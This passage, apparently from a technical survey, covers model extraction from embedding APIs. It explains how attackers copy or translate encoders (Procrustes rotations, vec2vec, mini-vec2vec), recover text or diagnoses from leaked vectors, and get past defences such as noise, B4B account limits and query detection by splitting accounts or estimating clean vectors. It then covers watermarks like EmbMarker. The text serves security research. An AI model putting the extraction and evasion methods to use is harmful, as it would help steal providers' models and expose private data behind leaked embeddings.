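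This could be called stealing because the combination can replace the API for searching an existing index. The combination also has the same form as the copies Tamber and colleagues made of OpenAI's encoder, except that they trained BERT's weights as well as the matrix.

The argument against counting translation as extraction is that the attacker learns very little from the target. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, compared with 110 million weights in BERT base. On a new index, the rotated open encoder returns exactly the same search results as before. The attacker has taken the provider's coordinate system but gained none of the target's ability to represent text, so translation is at most a weak form of extraction.

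### Fitting a rotation to paired vectors

The simplest case is an attacker who has the target's vectors for some known texts, either bought from the API or published by someone else. They embed the same N texts with the open encoder and put its vectors in the columns of a matrix X and the target's in the columns of Y. If one encoder returns shorter vectors, they pad these with zeros. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that minimises the total squared distance between matching columns:

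$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\ \|QX-Y\|_F^2$$

Schönemann published the standard solution in 1966. It takes one singular value decomposition:

$$YX^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad Q^{*}=UV^{\top}$$

This follows from expanding the squared distance. Since Q preserves lengths, the only term that depends on Q is −2 tr(QXYᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Substituting the decomposition turns tr(QXYᵀ) into tr(UᵀQVΣ). The matrix UᵀQV is orthogonal, so its diagonal entries are at most 1. The trace is therefore largest, and the distance smallest, when UᵀQV is the identity, which gives Q = UVᵀ.

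Suppose the attacker has the target's vectors for "cello" and "mortgage" but not for "violin".

| Text | Open encoder | Target encoder | Open encoder after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cello" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| "mortgage" | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| "violin" | (0.96, 0.28) | unknown | (0.48, 0.88) |

Here X is the identity, so YXᵀ is just Y, and its decomposition gives a rotation of 45° anticlockwise. The fit is imperfect because the open encoder places the two texts 90° apart and the target places them 74° apart. The best rotation divides this 16° difference equally, leaving each vector 8° off. That is good enough for a search, since the rotated vector for "violin" has a similarity of 0.99 to the target's stored vector for "cello" and 0.41 to its vector for "mortgage".

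An unconstrained matrix would fit both pairs exactly by squeezing the open encoder's space, but this would change the similarities between all other texts.

### A guarantee that weakens with dimension

Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved that two encoders with similar dot products must be close to rotations of each other. Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the dot products the two encoders give, taken over all pairs of texts, and let d be the number of coordinates. After the best rotation,

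$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Q^{*}x_i-y_i\|^2\le\sqrt{2d}\,\delta$$

If the dot products agree exactly, δ is 0 and the alignment is perfect. The bound is tight, meaning that some sets of vectors reach it.

The guarantee is weak for encoders of realistic size. With d = 768, the bound reaches 2, the typical squared distance between two unrelated vectors of length 1, when δ is only 0.051. An example of this worst case has two texts on each of the 768 axes. One encoder gives both texts on an axis the same vector, and the other gives them opposite vectors. Nearly all dot products agree, yet no rotation brings the average squared distance below 2. However, Maystre and colleagues compared all 21 pairings of seven open text encoders and found distances well below the bound.

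### Ten thousand pairs are enough

Maystre and colleagues then used the rotations for search. For each ordered pair of encoders, they embedded the documents with one and the queries with the other, and fitted the rotation on 10,000 documents. Search across encoders failed almost completely without the rotation but worked with it. In two of the three tests, searching a weaker encoder's index with a stronger encoder's rotated queries often gave better results than using the weaker encoder for both documents and queries.

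Gains levelled off at roughly 10,000 pairs, compared with the 8.7 million used for the full copy. Embedding 10,000 short texts with OpenAI's large model costs only cents. But all seven encoders were open, and the pairs came from the collections the researchers then searched. An attacker who doesn't know what an index contains would have to fit the rotation on other texts.

Rotations usually beat unconstrained linear maps, especially when the query encoder was the stronger of the two. Maystre and colleagues suggest that a rotation keeps useful geometry that an unconstrained map loses. When the query encoder was weaker, the unconstrained map sometimes did better.

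Face recognition gives similar results. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) aligned ArcFace with AdaFace, two face encoders trained on different photographs. They fitted the map on 70% of the people in a 500-person collection and tested it on the rest. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of non-matching pairs, the systems recognised 1.2% of true matches before alignment and 68.4% after a rotation. On two larger collections, the figures after rotation were 96.7% and 89.4%.

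Their identification scores for the same two encoders are even higher, at 98.5% or more, but may overstate how well the method works. As they define the test, the gallery can contain the query photograph itself, embedded by the other model.

Rubab and colleagues point out that if an organisation retrains its encoder after a leak of face embeddings, an attacker with sample images from both the old and new systems could estimate the map between their embeddings and match people across them. Earlier researchers had argued that an organisation could respond to a leak by retraining, since the old vectors would not match the new ones.

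### vec2vec: translation without pairs

An attacker with a stolen vector database may have no pairs, and may not know the texts or even which encoder produced the vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) presents vec2vec, a method designed for this situation. The attacker has the vectors, an open encoder, and general knowledge of the hidden documents, such as their language.

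The method depends on what Jha and colleagues call the strong Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge to a common latent space, even if their architectures and training examples differ, and that one can learn to translate between their embeddings without paired examples. If so, the two clouds of vectors have nearly the same shape, and the attacker can search for the translation that aligns them. The shape must also be irregular, because a perfectly round cloud would match itself after any rotation and the attacker couldn't tell which rotation was right.

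vec2vec uses a small network called an adapter to carry each encoder's vectors into a shared latent space. A common network processes the result, and an output adapter turns it into a vector in either of the original spaces. Training combines four losses:

- The adversarial loss uses extra networks, called discriminators, that learn to tell translated vectors from real ones while the translator learns to fool them. vec2vec applies this loss to the latent vectors too.
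- The reconstruction loss penalises changes to a vector that goes into the latent space and back to its own space.
- The cycle-consistency loss does the same for a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back.
- The vector space preservation loss penalises translations that distort the dot products between vectors.

The adversarial and cycle losses can't rule out every wrong translation. A translator could swap the regions for cooking and tax texts, then undo the swap on the way back, and the cloud as a whole might still look right. The dot products compared by the preservation loss help expose such a swap, because cooking and tax texts differ in how similar they are to other texts. When Jha and colleagues removed the preservation loss from one translator, its rate of correct matches fell from 91% to zero. Removing the cycle loss or the latent discriminators had the same effect.

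### How well vec2vec matched

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on one million passages per encoder from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia text. The two encoders never received the same passage. To test a translator, they translated a vector and ranked 8,192 real vectors by similarity to the result. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations for which the correct vector came first. Random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096.

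The baselines for vec2vec were the untranslated vectors and optimal transport, a family of methods for matching two sets of points. Optimal transport had an advantage in this comparison because it received both encoders' vectors for the same texts and only had to match them up.

| Translation | Untranslated, top-1 | Optimal transport, cosine and top-1 | vec2vec, cosine and top-1 | vec2vec, average rank |
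|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 to GTE (both BERT) | 100% | 0.86, 100% | 0.90, 100% | 1.01 |
| GTE to Stella (both BERT) | 100% | 0.71, 100% | 0.89, 100% | 1.00 |
| Granite to GTR (RoBERTa, T5) | 0% | 0.70, 0% | 0.80, 99% | 1.19 |
| GTR to E5 (T5, BERT) | 0% | 0.83, 0% | 0.83, 84% | 2.88 |
| E5 to GTR (BERT, T5) | 0% | 0.70, 0% | 0.74, 82% | 2.56 |

The evidence for vec2vec comes from the 14 translations between encoders with different backbones, where it scored between 82% and 100% and both baselines scored zero. Encoders that share a backbone provide no evidence, because their vectors match without translation. Fine-tuning from the same starting weights probably leaves the coordinates roughly in place.

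Cosine similarity is a misleading measure of how well two embedding spaces have been matched. Optimal transport and vec2vec both reached a similarity of 0.83 when translating GTR embeddings into E5's space, but only vec2vec found the right vectors. An encoder's vectors often share a large common component, so even a vector near their average is highly similar to all of them.

### Domain shift, small leaks and failed runs

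The same translators did well on tweets, with top-1 accuracy between 53% and 100%, but poorly on hospital records. When the two encoders had different backbones, accuracy on the records ranged from 1% to 60%, and half of the 14 translations scored 12% or less. Even when the encoders shared a backbone, translation often lowered accuracy. From E5 to GTE, untranslated vectors matched 98% of the records, while translated vectors matched 60%.

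A real leak would also be harder to exploit than these tests suggest. The translators had trained on a million Wikipedia-related vectors from the "unknown" encoder before they were tested on hospital records. Someone who stole a hospital's database would have only medical vectors from that encoder, and would have to align them with whatever texts they could collect.

Accuracy also depends on how many vectors leak. When Jha and colleagues reduced the number of vectors from the unknown encoder, top-1 accuracy in translating GTE to GTR fell from 92% with 500,000 vectors to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

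The method can fail when the two encoders are very different. Translations from text encoders into the space of CLIP, which also learned from images, scored between 0% and 35%. A large difference in size was less of a problem. Vec2vec scored about 90% between GTE and a Qwen encoder with 37 times as many weights, though in an easier test with 1,024 candidates.

Training is also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed number of epochs. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for their main results. An attacker without paired embeddings can't measure accuracy, so they would have to choose a run by another measure, such as the training losses. For the main encoders, each full run took one to seven days on a GPU.

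### mini-vec2vec replaces the adversarial training

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a nearly orthogonal linear map can also match the two spaces. The procedure first subtracts the average vector from each set of embeddings and scales the vectors to length 1. It then uses cluster centres as landmarks that exist in both spaces.

Suppose the leaked vectors form clusters 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker's own texts form clusters about sport, politics and cooking. The attacker compares the similarities between cluster centres.

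| Attacker's clusters | Similarity | Leaked clusters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport and politics | 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| Politics and cooking | 0.3 | 1 and 2 | 0.3 |
| Sport and cooking | 0.1 | 2 and 3 | 0.1 |

The two lists agree only if cluster 1 is politics, 2 is cooking and 3 is sport. With real data the numbers agree only roughly, and 20 clusters allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, so Dar used an approximate solver. It looks for the permutation π that maximises

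$$\sum_{i,j} S^{A}_{ij}\,S^{B}_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

where S^A and S^B hold the similarities between centres in the two spaces.

Once the centres are matched, vectors from the two spaces can be compared by their lists of similarities to the centres. Dar repeated the clustering and matching 30 times and joined the lists to limit the effect of a few bad matches. The procedure then pairs each vector in one space with the average of the 50 vectors in the other that have the most similar lists. Solving the Procrustes problem on these artificial pairs gives a first rotation.

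The procedure then refines the map over repeated rounds. Each round applies the current map, finds new neighbours directly in the other space, averages them, solves the Procrustes problem again and mixes the new map with the old one. Finally, the procedure clusters both spaces again and uses the matched cluster centres to correct the map.

Dar tested the same 20 translations between text encoders, using 60,000 Natural Questions sentences in total. Top-1 accuracy was between 96% and 100% for all of them. Dar's method was more accurate than vec2vec from E5 to GTR (96% versus 82%) but less accurate from Stella to GTR (96% versus 100%). A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and three runs per pair gave almost identical results.

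The exception was GTR and GTE, for which the method often found a worse solution until Dar raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30. Even the failed runs reached about 90% accuracy, but as with vec2vec, an attacker without paired data would have trouble noticing that a run had failed. Dar also tested only Natural Questions, so the results don't show whether the linear method works better on medical records or CLIP.

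Matching accuracy can be high even when the translated vectors are not close to the true ones. With the average vector removed, the final cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was between 0.49 and 0.71, or angles of about 61° to 45°. In hundreds of dimensions, a vector 60° from its target can still be nearer to it than to any of 8,191 others. Such a translation can identify a document among known candidates, but it falls far short of the "same vectors" grade.

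### Vector Linking and the limits of shared geometry

*Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the premise of a shared geometry on newer and larger encoders, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. The researchers grouped pairs of texts by their distance under one encoder, then measured how well the two encoders' distances correlated within each group. The correlation was above 0.8 for close pairs from one collection of arguments and fell towards zero for distant pairs.

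The agreement between encoders also has a theoretical explanation. Under idealised assumptions about contrastive training, two encoders preserve distances within a small neighbourhood up to a scale factor. The result doesn't extend to distant texts, and the measured agreement was much weaker for encoders without contrastive training.

This narrows the premise behind vec2vec but doesn't contradict the matching results. A single rotation can place a vector nearest to the other encoder's embedding of the same text, even if the two encoders put different distances between unrelated texts, such as a recipe and a tax form.

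Chen and colleagues used the local agreement for a different task, matching vectors of the same documents across two databases that use different encoders. The databases share only some documents, and the attacker already knows 15 to 30 matching pairs. Their method represents each vector by its distances to a sample of the known pairs, then selects vectors with similar distances as candidate matches. It repeats this with many samples and adds the matches that recur most often to the known pairs for the next round.

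The method was given 15 known pairs and two sets of scientific abstracts with a 30% overlap. It found 88% of the shared documents across the OpenAI and Mistral encoders, and 84% of its proposed matches were correct. Procrustes alignment found 5% of the shared documents. Because 15 pairs fix a rotation in at most 15 of more than a thousand dimensions, Procrustes was bound to do poorly, so the comparison is little evidence of how well rotations fitted on 10,000 pairs would work.

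On a collection of 5.4 million Wikipedia texts, with 30 known pairs, the method found 69% of the shared documents in under an hour on one GPU, and 94% of its matches were correct. This produced more than a million new pairs, and an attacker could fit a rotation on them without querying either encoder. Unlike vec2vec, however, the method needs some documents in both databases and a few known matches to start from.

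### What an attacker learns from a leaked database

vec2vec needs only vectors from the target encoder, whereas copying the encoder also requires knowing the inputs that produced them. Someone without an API key can therefore use vec2vec, and the provider has no queries to monitor. It lets the attacker interpret stolen vectors by translating them into an open encoder's space. The translator also works in reverse, from the open encoder's space to the target's, but it can't add information about the text that the open encoder didn't capture.

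Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of hospital records and compared each translated vector with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the two encoders had different backbones, at least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9% to 36% of the records. When the right encoder embedded both the records and the descriptions, the figure was at least 76%.

They also applied an existing embedding inversion method, which reconstructs text from vectors, to translated vectors of 50 company emails. For the best pair of encoders, a language model classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original. This is a lenient test because any leaked information counts. For example, a notice that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a garbled line about an "upcoming expense statement".

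An attacker who knows the encoder and can query it recovers much more. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, an inverter trained on embeddings from text-embedding-3-small reproduced 24.5% of short general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones word for word, not counting differences in capitalization or surrounding spaces.

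## Altering or limiting the returned vectors: when attacks fail

A provider can try to stop extraction by altering the vectors its encoder returns. Suppose the API returns T(f(x)) for input x, where f is the encoder and T is a fixed alteration such as rounding. Customers train classifiers on the altered vectors, and an attacker trains a copy to reproduce them. A perfect copy would return T(f(x)) for every input, so any classifier that works on the API's vectors would work equally well on the copy's. A fixed alteration therefore protects the encoder only if it makes the vectors harder to imitate without making them less useful.

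Random noise has a further weakness. If the noise ε averages zero and doesn't depend on the input, the expected squared error of a copy is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f(x)-f(x)-\varepsilon\|^2=\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every copy, so the best copy is still the one that matches f. Noise forces the attacker to use more queries, but the finished copy returns clean vectors, while the customer still gets a noisy vector for every new input.

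### Zeroing, rounding and poisoning

Liu and colleagues tested three alterations against their StolenEncoder attack. One keeps the k numbers with the largest absolute values in each 512-number vector and sets the rest to zero. The table shows percentage accuracy on traffic signs, first for a customer using the altered vectors and then for the copy.

| Numbers kept | STL10 encoder | Food101 encoder | CIFAR10 encoder |
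|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (no defence) | 75.0 / 74.6 | 79.7 / 78.1 | 80.7 / 79.4 |
| 200 | 75.0 / 75.1 | 79.3 / 78.3 | 80.6 / 78.9 |
| 100 | 72.9 / 74.9 | 76.4 / 78.3 | 78.1 / 78.7 |
| 50 | 67.9 / 72.7 | 69.4 / 77.1 | 72.6 / 74.5 |
| 30 | 61.0 / 69.8 | 62.9 / 75.8 | 68.2 / 69.5 |
| 10 | 48.7 / 63.4 | 47.4 / 61.3 | 56.6 / 61.4 |
| 5 | 41.1 / 47.8 | 36.4 / 28.2 | 47.8 / 51.6 |
| 1 | 18.6 / 17.6 | 16.7 / 17.6 | 26.3 / 21.1 |

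When the API returned only 30 numbers per vector, customers of the Food101 encoder lost 16.8 points and the copy lost 2.3, probably because customers have to classify each new image from 30 numbers, while the copy produces its own full vector. The copy lost more than customers did in only four of the 21 altered settings. In one of these, with 200 numbers from the CIFAR10 encoder, the difference was half a point. In the other three, the API returned only one or five numbers, and customers also lost more than 43 points.

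Rounding to one decimal also hurt customers more than attackers, lowering customers' accuracy by 7.8 to 9.6 points and the copies' accuracy by at most 2.4. Liu and colleagues describe both accuracies as insensitive to rounding, which fits their results for two and three decimals but not for one. The right precision also depends on the encoder. In a vector of length 1 with 1,536 numbers, a typical number is about 0.026, so one-decimal precision would round nearly all of them to zero.

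Poisoning gave the provider its best result. For each query, the provider uses its own copy of the encoder to simulate an attacker and looks for the small change to the vector that would most increase the attacker's training loss. These are the results for the CIFAR10 encoder.

| Maximum length of the change | Customer | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 80.7 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 71.1 |
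| 5 | 80.4 | 72.9 |
| 7 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| 10 | 66.9 | 57.6 |

At a length of 3, the copy lost 8.3 points of accuracy and the customer lost nothing. The copy's 71.1% is slightly below the 71.4% that an attacker could reach by training on the same number of images without querying the API, so in this setting the purchased vectors gave the attacker no advantage in recognising traffic signs. Liu and colleagues conclude that poisoning is insufficient, which fits the other two encoders better. At the same length, the Food101 copy lost 5.3 points and its customer 5.6, and the STL10 copy lost 0.9 and its customer 1.4.

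The test also favoured the provider, who knew the attacker's loss function, image alterations and settings. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that a provider who wants to protect customers from the effects of the altered vectors would have to model their classifiers too, without knowing their tasks or labels.

### Noise that doesn't average zero

Dziedzic and colleagues added random noise to the vectors returned by a CIFAR10 encoder. Zero-mean noise reduced the customer's accuracy about as much as the copy's. At the highest noise level, the customer's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.1% and the copy's from 66.3% to 63.4%.

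Noise with an average of 10 in every coordinate looked like a more promising defense. At a standard deviation of 1, it lowered the copy's score from 66.3% to 56.9% and the customer's only from 67.1% to 65.7%. Raising the standard deviation to 4 barely lowered the copy's score further, so most of the drop probably came from the constant shift of 10. An attacker could remove that shift by subtracting the average of the returned vectors before training. Dziedzic and colleagues describe the attacker in this test as non-adaptive.

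### B4B: more noise for accounts that explore more

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating accounts differently depending on the inputs they send. The defence assumes that a customer with one task sends similar inputs, while someone copying the whole encoder sends inputs whose embeddings are spread across the embedding space.

To measure this, the API sorts every vector it returns into one of 4,096 buckets by locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts similar vectors in the same bucket. In a common version of the technique, 12 random planes cut through the space, and the sides on which a vector falls give its bucket. An account's coverage E is the share of buckets it has filled so far. The API then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

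$$\sigma(E)=\lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,E/\beta}-1\right)$$

The main experiments used λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8, so the noise reaches about 1 when the account has filled 80% of the buckets. The formula gives these values:

| Coverage | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise σ | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.0 |

Fifty thousand queries from a simple task such as CIFAR10 or house-number recognition filled less than 30% of the buckets, while about 100,000 ImageNet images filled 80%.

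Dubiński and colleagues tested the defence on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. LAION is a large collection of images from the web.

| User and queries | Defence | CIFAR10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | None | 90.4 | 75.5 | 91.2 |
| Customer | B4B | 90.2 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| Copy, 50,000 ImageNet | None | 65.2 | 63.1 | 88.5 |
| Copy, 50,000 ImageNet | B4B | 35.7 | 19.7 | 70.0 |
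| Copy, 100,000 ImageNet | None | 68.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| Copy, 100,000 ImageNet | B4B | 12.0 | 20.0 | 69.6 |
| Copy, 100,000 LAION | None | 64.9 | 59.0 | 84.5 |
| Copy, 100,000 LAION | B4B | 41.0 | 34.4 | 72.9 |

Fixed noise with σ = 10 lowered the 50,000-query copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 36.3%, about as low as B4B did, but it also lowered the customer's accuracy to 65.1%. With B4B, the customer's accuracy was 90.2%.

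The customer's 65.1% is hard to reconcile with how Dubiński and colleagues chose their settings. They report that accuracy on all four test tasks falls to chance at a σ of roughly 0.5, a twentieth of the noise in this comparison. The discrepancy may arise because one classifier was trained on noisy vectors and the other was not. The settings also don't transfer between encoders. Dubiński and colleagues had to raise α to 1,000 for DINO, whose vectors are about a thousand times larger in magnitude.

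### The first few thousand queries

Each query can fill at most one new bucket, so with the main settings, an account's first 2,731 queries can't raise σ above 0.1. Dubiński and colleagues measured a loss of less than one point in a copy made with that much noise. B4B would probably have almost no effect on attacks with 2,500 queries, such as StolenEncoder's on CIFAR10 encoders. It does more to protect encoders that take many more queries to copy, such as the ImageNet encoder in the table.

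A provider can make the noise start earlier. With β = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the customer still scored 90.2% on CIFAR10, while the copy trained on 50,000 queries fell to 20.0%. The safe window shrinks to about 1,200 queries. But the noise rises from 0.1 at 30% coverage to 4.6 at 40%, so a customer whose task is a little broader than CIFAR10 could receive vectors too noisy to use.

### Broad customers and narrow attackers

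Some honest customers have broad needs. A stock-photo company that indexes 100,000 pictures of all kinds would fill about as many buckets as the LAION attacker and receive the same noise. Its index would then mix clean vectors for early photographs with noisy vectors for later ones. The broadest honest task that Dubiński and colleagues measured was classifying 118 dog breeds, which filled more buckets than CIFAR10 but fewer than all of ImageNet. They did not test a general search service. For text encoders, coverage may not distinguish attackers from customers at all, since the queries in the attack on OpenAI's encoder looked like ordinary search traffic.

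The assumption also fails for an attacker who wants only one domain. In their earlier study, Dziedzic and colleagues copied what appears to be the same ImageNet encoder using 50,000 CIFAR10 images as queries. The copy scored 75.7% on CIFAR10, compared with 65.2% for the best copy made with 50,000 ImageNet training images. Under its main settings, B4B would add almost no noise to the vectors returned to this attacker, because σ is less than 0.0002 for CIFAR10 queries. The copy was poor elsewhere, scoring only 27.3% on STL10, so B4B would still have protected most of what makes the encoder valuable.

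### Splitting the work between accounts

An attacker could open several accounts and keep each account's coverage low. To prevent this, B4B gives every account its own secret transformation of the vectors, for example an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), a reordering of the numbers or a conversion to binary. The attacker then has to send some of the same inputs from different accounts and learn to translate between the accounts' vectors before combining the results.

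The affine map left the customer's CIFAR10 accuracy at 90.2%. The binary version was the hardest to translate, but it lowered accuracy on house numbers from 75.5% to 68.4%. In the attack tests, which used affine maps, two accounts with 50,000 queries each produced a copy that scored 39.6% on CIFAR10. Six accounts with 16,700 queries each produced one that scored 26.6%. Dubiński and colleagues report that ten accounts would leave no data for training the copy, because the overlapping queries would use up the query budget.

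That last result depends on the size of the overlap, which was 10,000 queries. Without noise, 2,049 suitable pairs are enough to solve for an affine map between vectors of 2,048 numbers. More pairs are needed with noise, but the vectors returned for an account's first queries contain very little.

The experiments measured only classification, and a general affine map can spoil search without harming a linear classifier. A rotation would avoid that problem, but two customers could no longer share an index or use each other's published embeddings. Reordering the numbers in each vector would also ruin vectors that customers want to shorten.

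*ADAGE* (2025) extends account-specific transformations to networks that embed graphs. It reports that stealing the model through two accounts would take about 162 times as much computing as retraining it from scratch, and 1,107 times as much through 20 accounts. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, argues that ADAGE is vulnerable to early attacks because it needs a history of queries before it reacts. B4B has the same weakness.

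### BESA estimates the clean vectors

Attackers can also try to undo an alteration. Ren and colleagues designed BESA to do this before the copy's training begins. The attacker trains encoders on public images and applies known defences to their outputs, which gives pairs of altered and clean vectors. The attacker uses these pairs to train some networks to recognise the defence and others to estimate the clean vector, then runs an ordinary attack with the estimates in place of the vectors the API returned.

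BESA requires a good guess at the provider's defence, but no knowledge of the target's architecture or training data and no extra queries. The experiments used 128 of the attacker's own encoders by default, and training the recovery network took four to nine hours, depending on the dataset. The table gives the accuracy of StolenEncoder's copies without and with BESA.

| Task | Largest k kept | Rounding | Random noise |
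|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 / 98.2 | 85.5 / 97.7 | 83.6 / 97.2 |
| CIFAR10 | 63.6 / 76.1 | 64.6 / 77.2 | 62.3 / 78.6 |
| House numbers | 61.2 / 69.3 | 60.9 / 70.1 | 62.5 / 68.8 |
| ImageNette | 69.4 / 74.3 | 67.2 / 72.1 | 68.1 / 75.7 |

The largest gain, 24.63 points, came on digits, with a simpler attack than StolenEncoder and a target that combined rounding with noise. Ren and colleagues don't report the accuracy of copies made from undefended targets, so readers can't tell how much of the lost accuracy BESA recovered. They also leave out the customer's accuracy, which matters because there is no point in defeating a defence that ruins the product. As evidence that alterations work, they cite experiments by Liu and colleagues in which a copy's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 42.1%, but the customer's accuracy in the same setting also fell, from 79.7% to 49.5%.

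The gains against rounding are surprising, since rounding had barely hurt the copies that Liu and colleagues made. Ren and colleagues may have rounded more coarsely, but they don't say how many decimal places they kept.

The tests of BESA on unfamiliar defences are harder to trust. BESA was trained on two of the defences and tested on the third, and it raised accuracy by between 3 and 18 points. But the attacks without BESA scored very differently than in the main test. Against a target that kept only the largest numbers in each vector, StolenEncoder without BESA scored 62.4% on digits, compared with 87.4% in the main test. BESA's training can't affect an attack that doesn't use it, so something else must have changed between the tests.

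Ren and colleagues did not test BESA against B4B's growing noise or its account-specific transformations.

### Puzzles, prices and rate limits

A provider can leave the vectors unchanged and instead require proof of work, where the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read each answer. An existing scheme for classifiers gives harder puzzles to users whose queries reveal more about the model, as estimated from the predicted class probabilities. Dziedzic and colleagues explain that encoders return no such probabilities, and that the provider can't define a normal query when customers may have any task. The provider could still give every user the same puzzle. If each puzzle took one second, 5,000 queries would take 83 minutes. The 8.7 million queries in the attack on OpenAI's text encoder would take 101 days on one processor core, or about a day on a hundred. A customer embedding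 as many documents would have to do the same work.

Raising the price has similar effects. The table shows how a tenfold increase would change the cost of attacking the two text encoders and Clarifai's image encoder, using Clarifai's 2022 price. The text totals include the cost of renting graphics cards for a BERT-large copy, which would stay the same.

| Attack | Vectors now | Vectors at ten times the price | Total now | Total then |
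|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, 5,000 queries | $16 | $160 | About $16 | About $160 |
| Cohere, 8.7 million pairs | $68 | $680 | $266 | $878 |
| OpenAI, 8.7 million pairs | $88 | $880 | $286 | $1,078 |

None of these totals would deter a company, and raising the price would give customers a stronger reason to steal the encoder. Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai $931.60 to embed their test images, and using the stolen copy instead could have saved them about $916. At ten times the price, it would save about $9,156. Charging more for heavy use would also raise the customer's bill before the attacker's, because embedding those images took about 291,000 queries, 58 times as many as the attack.

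A rate limit works better against large attacks than small ones. At 10,000 queries a day, an attacker could finish the Clarifai attack in an afternoon but would need almost two and a half years for the text attack. The same limit would make a customer with a million documents wait 100 days for an index.

### Looking for attackers in the query log

Many defences for classifiers assume that an attacker's queries will look unlike the target's training data. Zhao and colleagues describe some that return misleading answers only to such queries. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng (2025) criticises this assumption and proposes a defence that does not rely on it, and *T2S* (2026) notes that providers have trouble identifying malicious queries in practice. The assumption is especially unsuitable for encoders because customers buy them for inputs of every kind. Dziedzic and colleagues say that PRADA, a well-known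 detector, does not generalise to attacks that use only natural data.

A more plausible defense is for the provider to look for queries that are altered versions of the same image. Dziedzic and colleagues replaced the vectors returned for suspected repeats with heavy noise. This lowered the stolen copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 53.1% to 41.2% and a legitimate customer's from 66.9% to 65.4%. The method might catch RDA, which sends repeated views of an image, but not StolenEncoder, which sends each image only once.

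Attackers can also avoid detection by dividing their queries among accounts. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), most deployed defences analyse one account at a time. *D-ADD* (2025) examines at most 64 neighbouring queries from an account, and its developers estimate, based on attacks on classifiers, that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to evade it.

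Independent testing of defences has begun for language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests three query detectors, including PRADA, against several extraction attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries each. There seems to be no comparable test for commercial encoders, and the results for B4B come from the researchers who designed it.

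## Proving that an encoder was copied

A provider that can't prevent extraction may still want to show afterwards that a rival's encoder is a copy. General resemblance is weak evidence, since independently trained text encoders often arrange texts in similar ways. Researchers have developed two more specific kinds. A watermark is a secret pattern that the provider adds to the vectors it returns, so that a copy trained on them will reproduce it. An ownership test checks for traces that the provider's training data left in the original encoder and that the copy may have inherited, so the provider doesn't have to alter the vectors.

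Both kinds of evidence must survive copying, even when the attacker tries to remove them, and must be absent from independently trained encoders. The provider must also be able to check for them through the suspect's API, because the suspect will not share its weights.

### EmbMarker marks texts that contain secret words

Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, proposed EmbMarker, which they believed was the first watermark for text embedding APIs. The provider randomly picks 20 trigger words of middling frequency (between 0.5% and 1% in a general corpus) and chooses a secret vector t. If a text with embedding e contains k different trigger words, the API mixes in the secret vector with weight q:

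$$q=\frac{\min(k,4)}{4},\qquad e'=\frac{(1-q)\,e+q\,t}{\|(1-q)\,e+q\,t\|}$$

Suppose the trigger words include "council" and "bridge", the secret vector is (0, 1), and the clean embedding of "The council closed the bridge" is (1, 0). The text contains two trigger words, so q is 0.5 and the mixture is (0.5, 0.5). The API scales this to length 1 and returns (0.71, 0.71), which raises the text's similarity to the secret vector from 0 to 0.71. With one trigger word, the API would return (0.95, 0.32), which is still close to the clean embedding. With four, it would return the secret vector, (0, 1).

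A copy trained on such vectors learns to place texts containing trigger words closer to t. To test a suspected copy, the provider sends it texts made of four trigger words and texts made of four other words, and computes the similarity of each returned embedding to t. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two groups of similarities. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. Peng and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.005. Six texts of each kind are enough if every text with trigger words is more similar to t than every text without them, since the p-value is then 2/924, or about 0.002.

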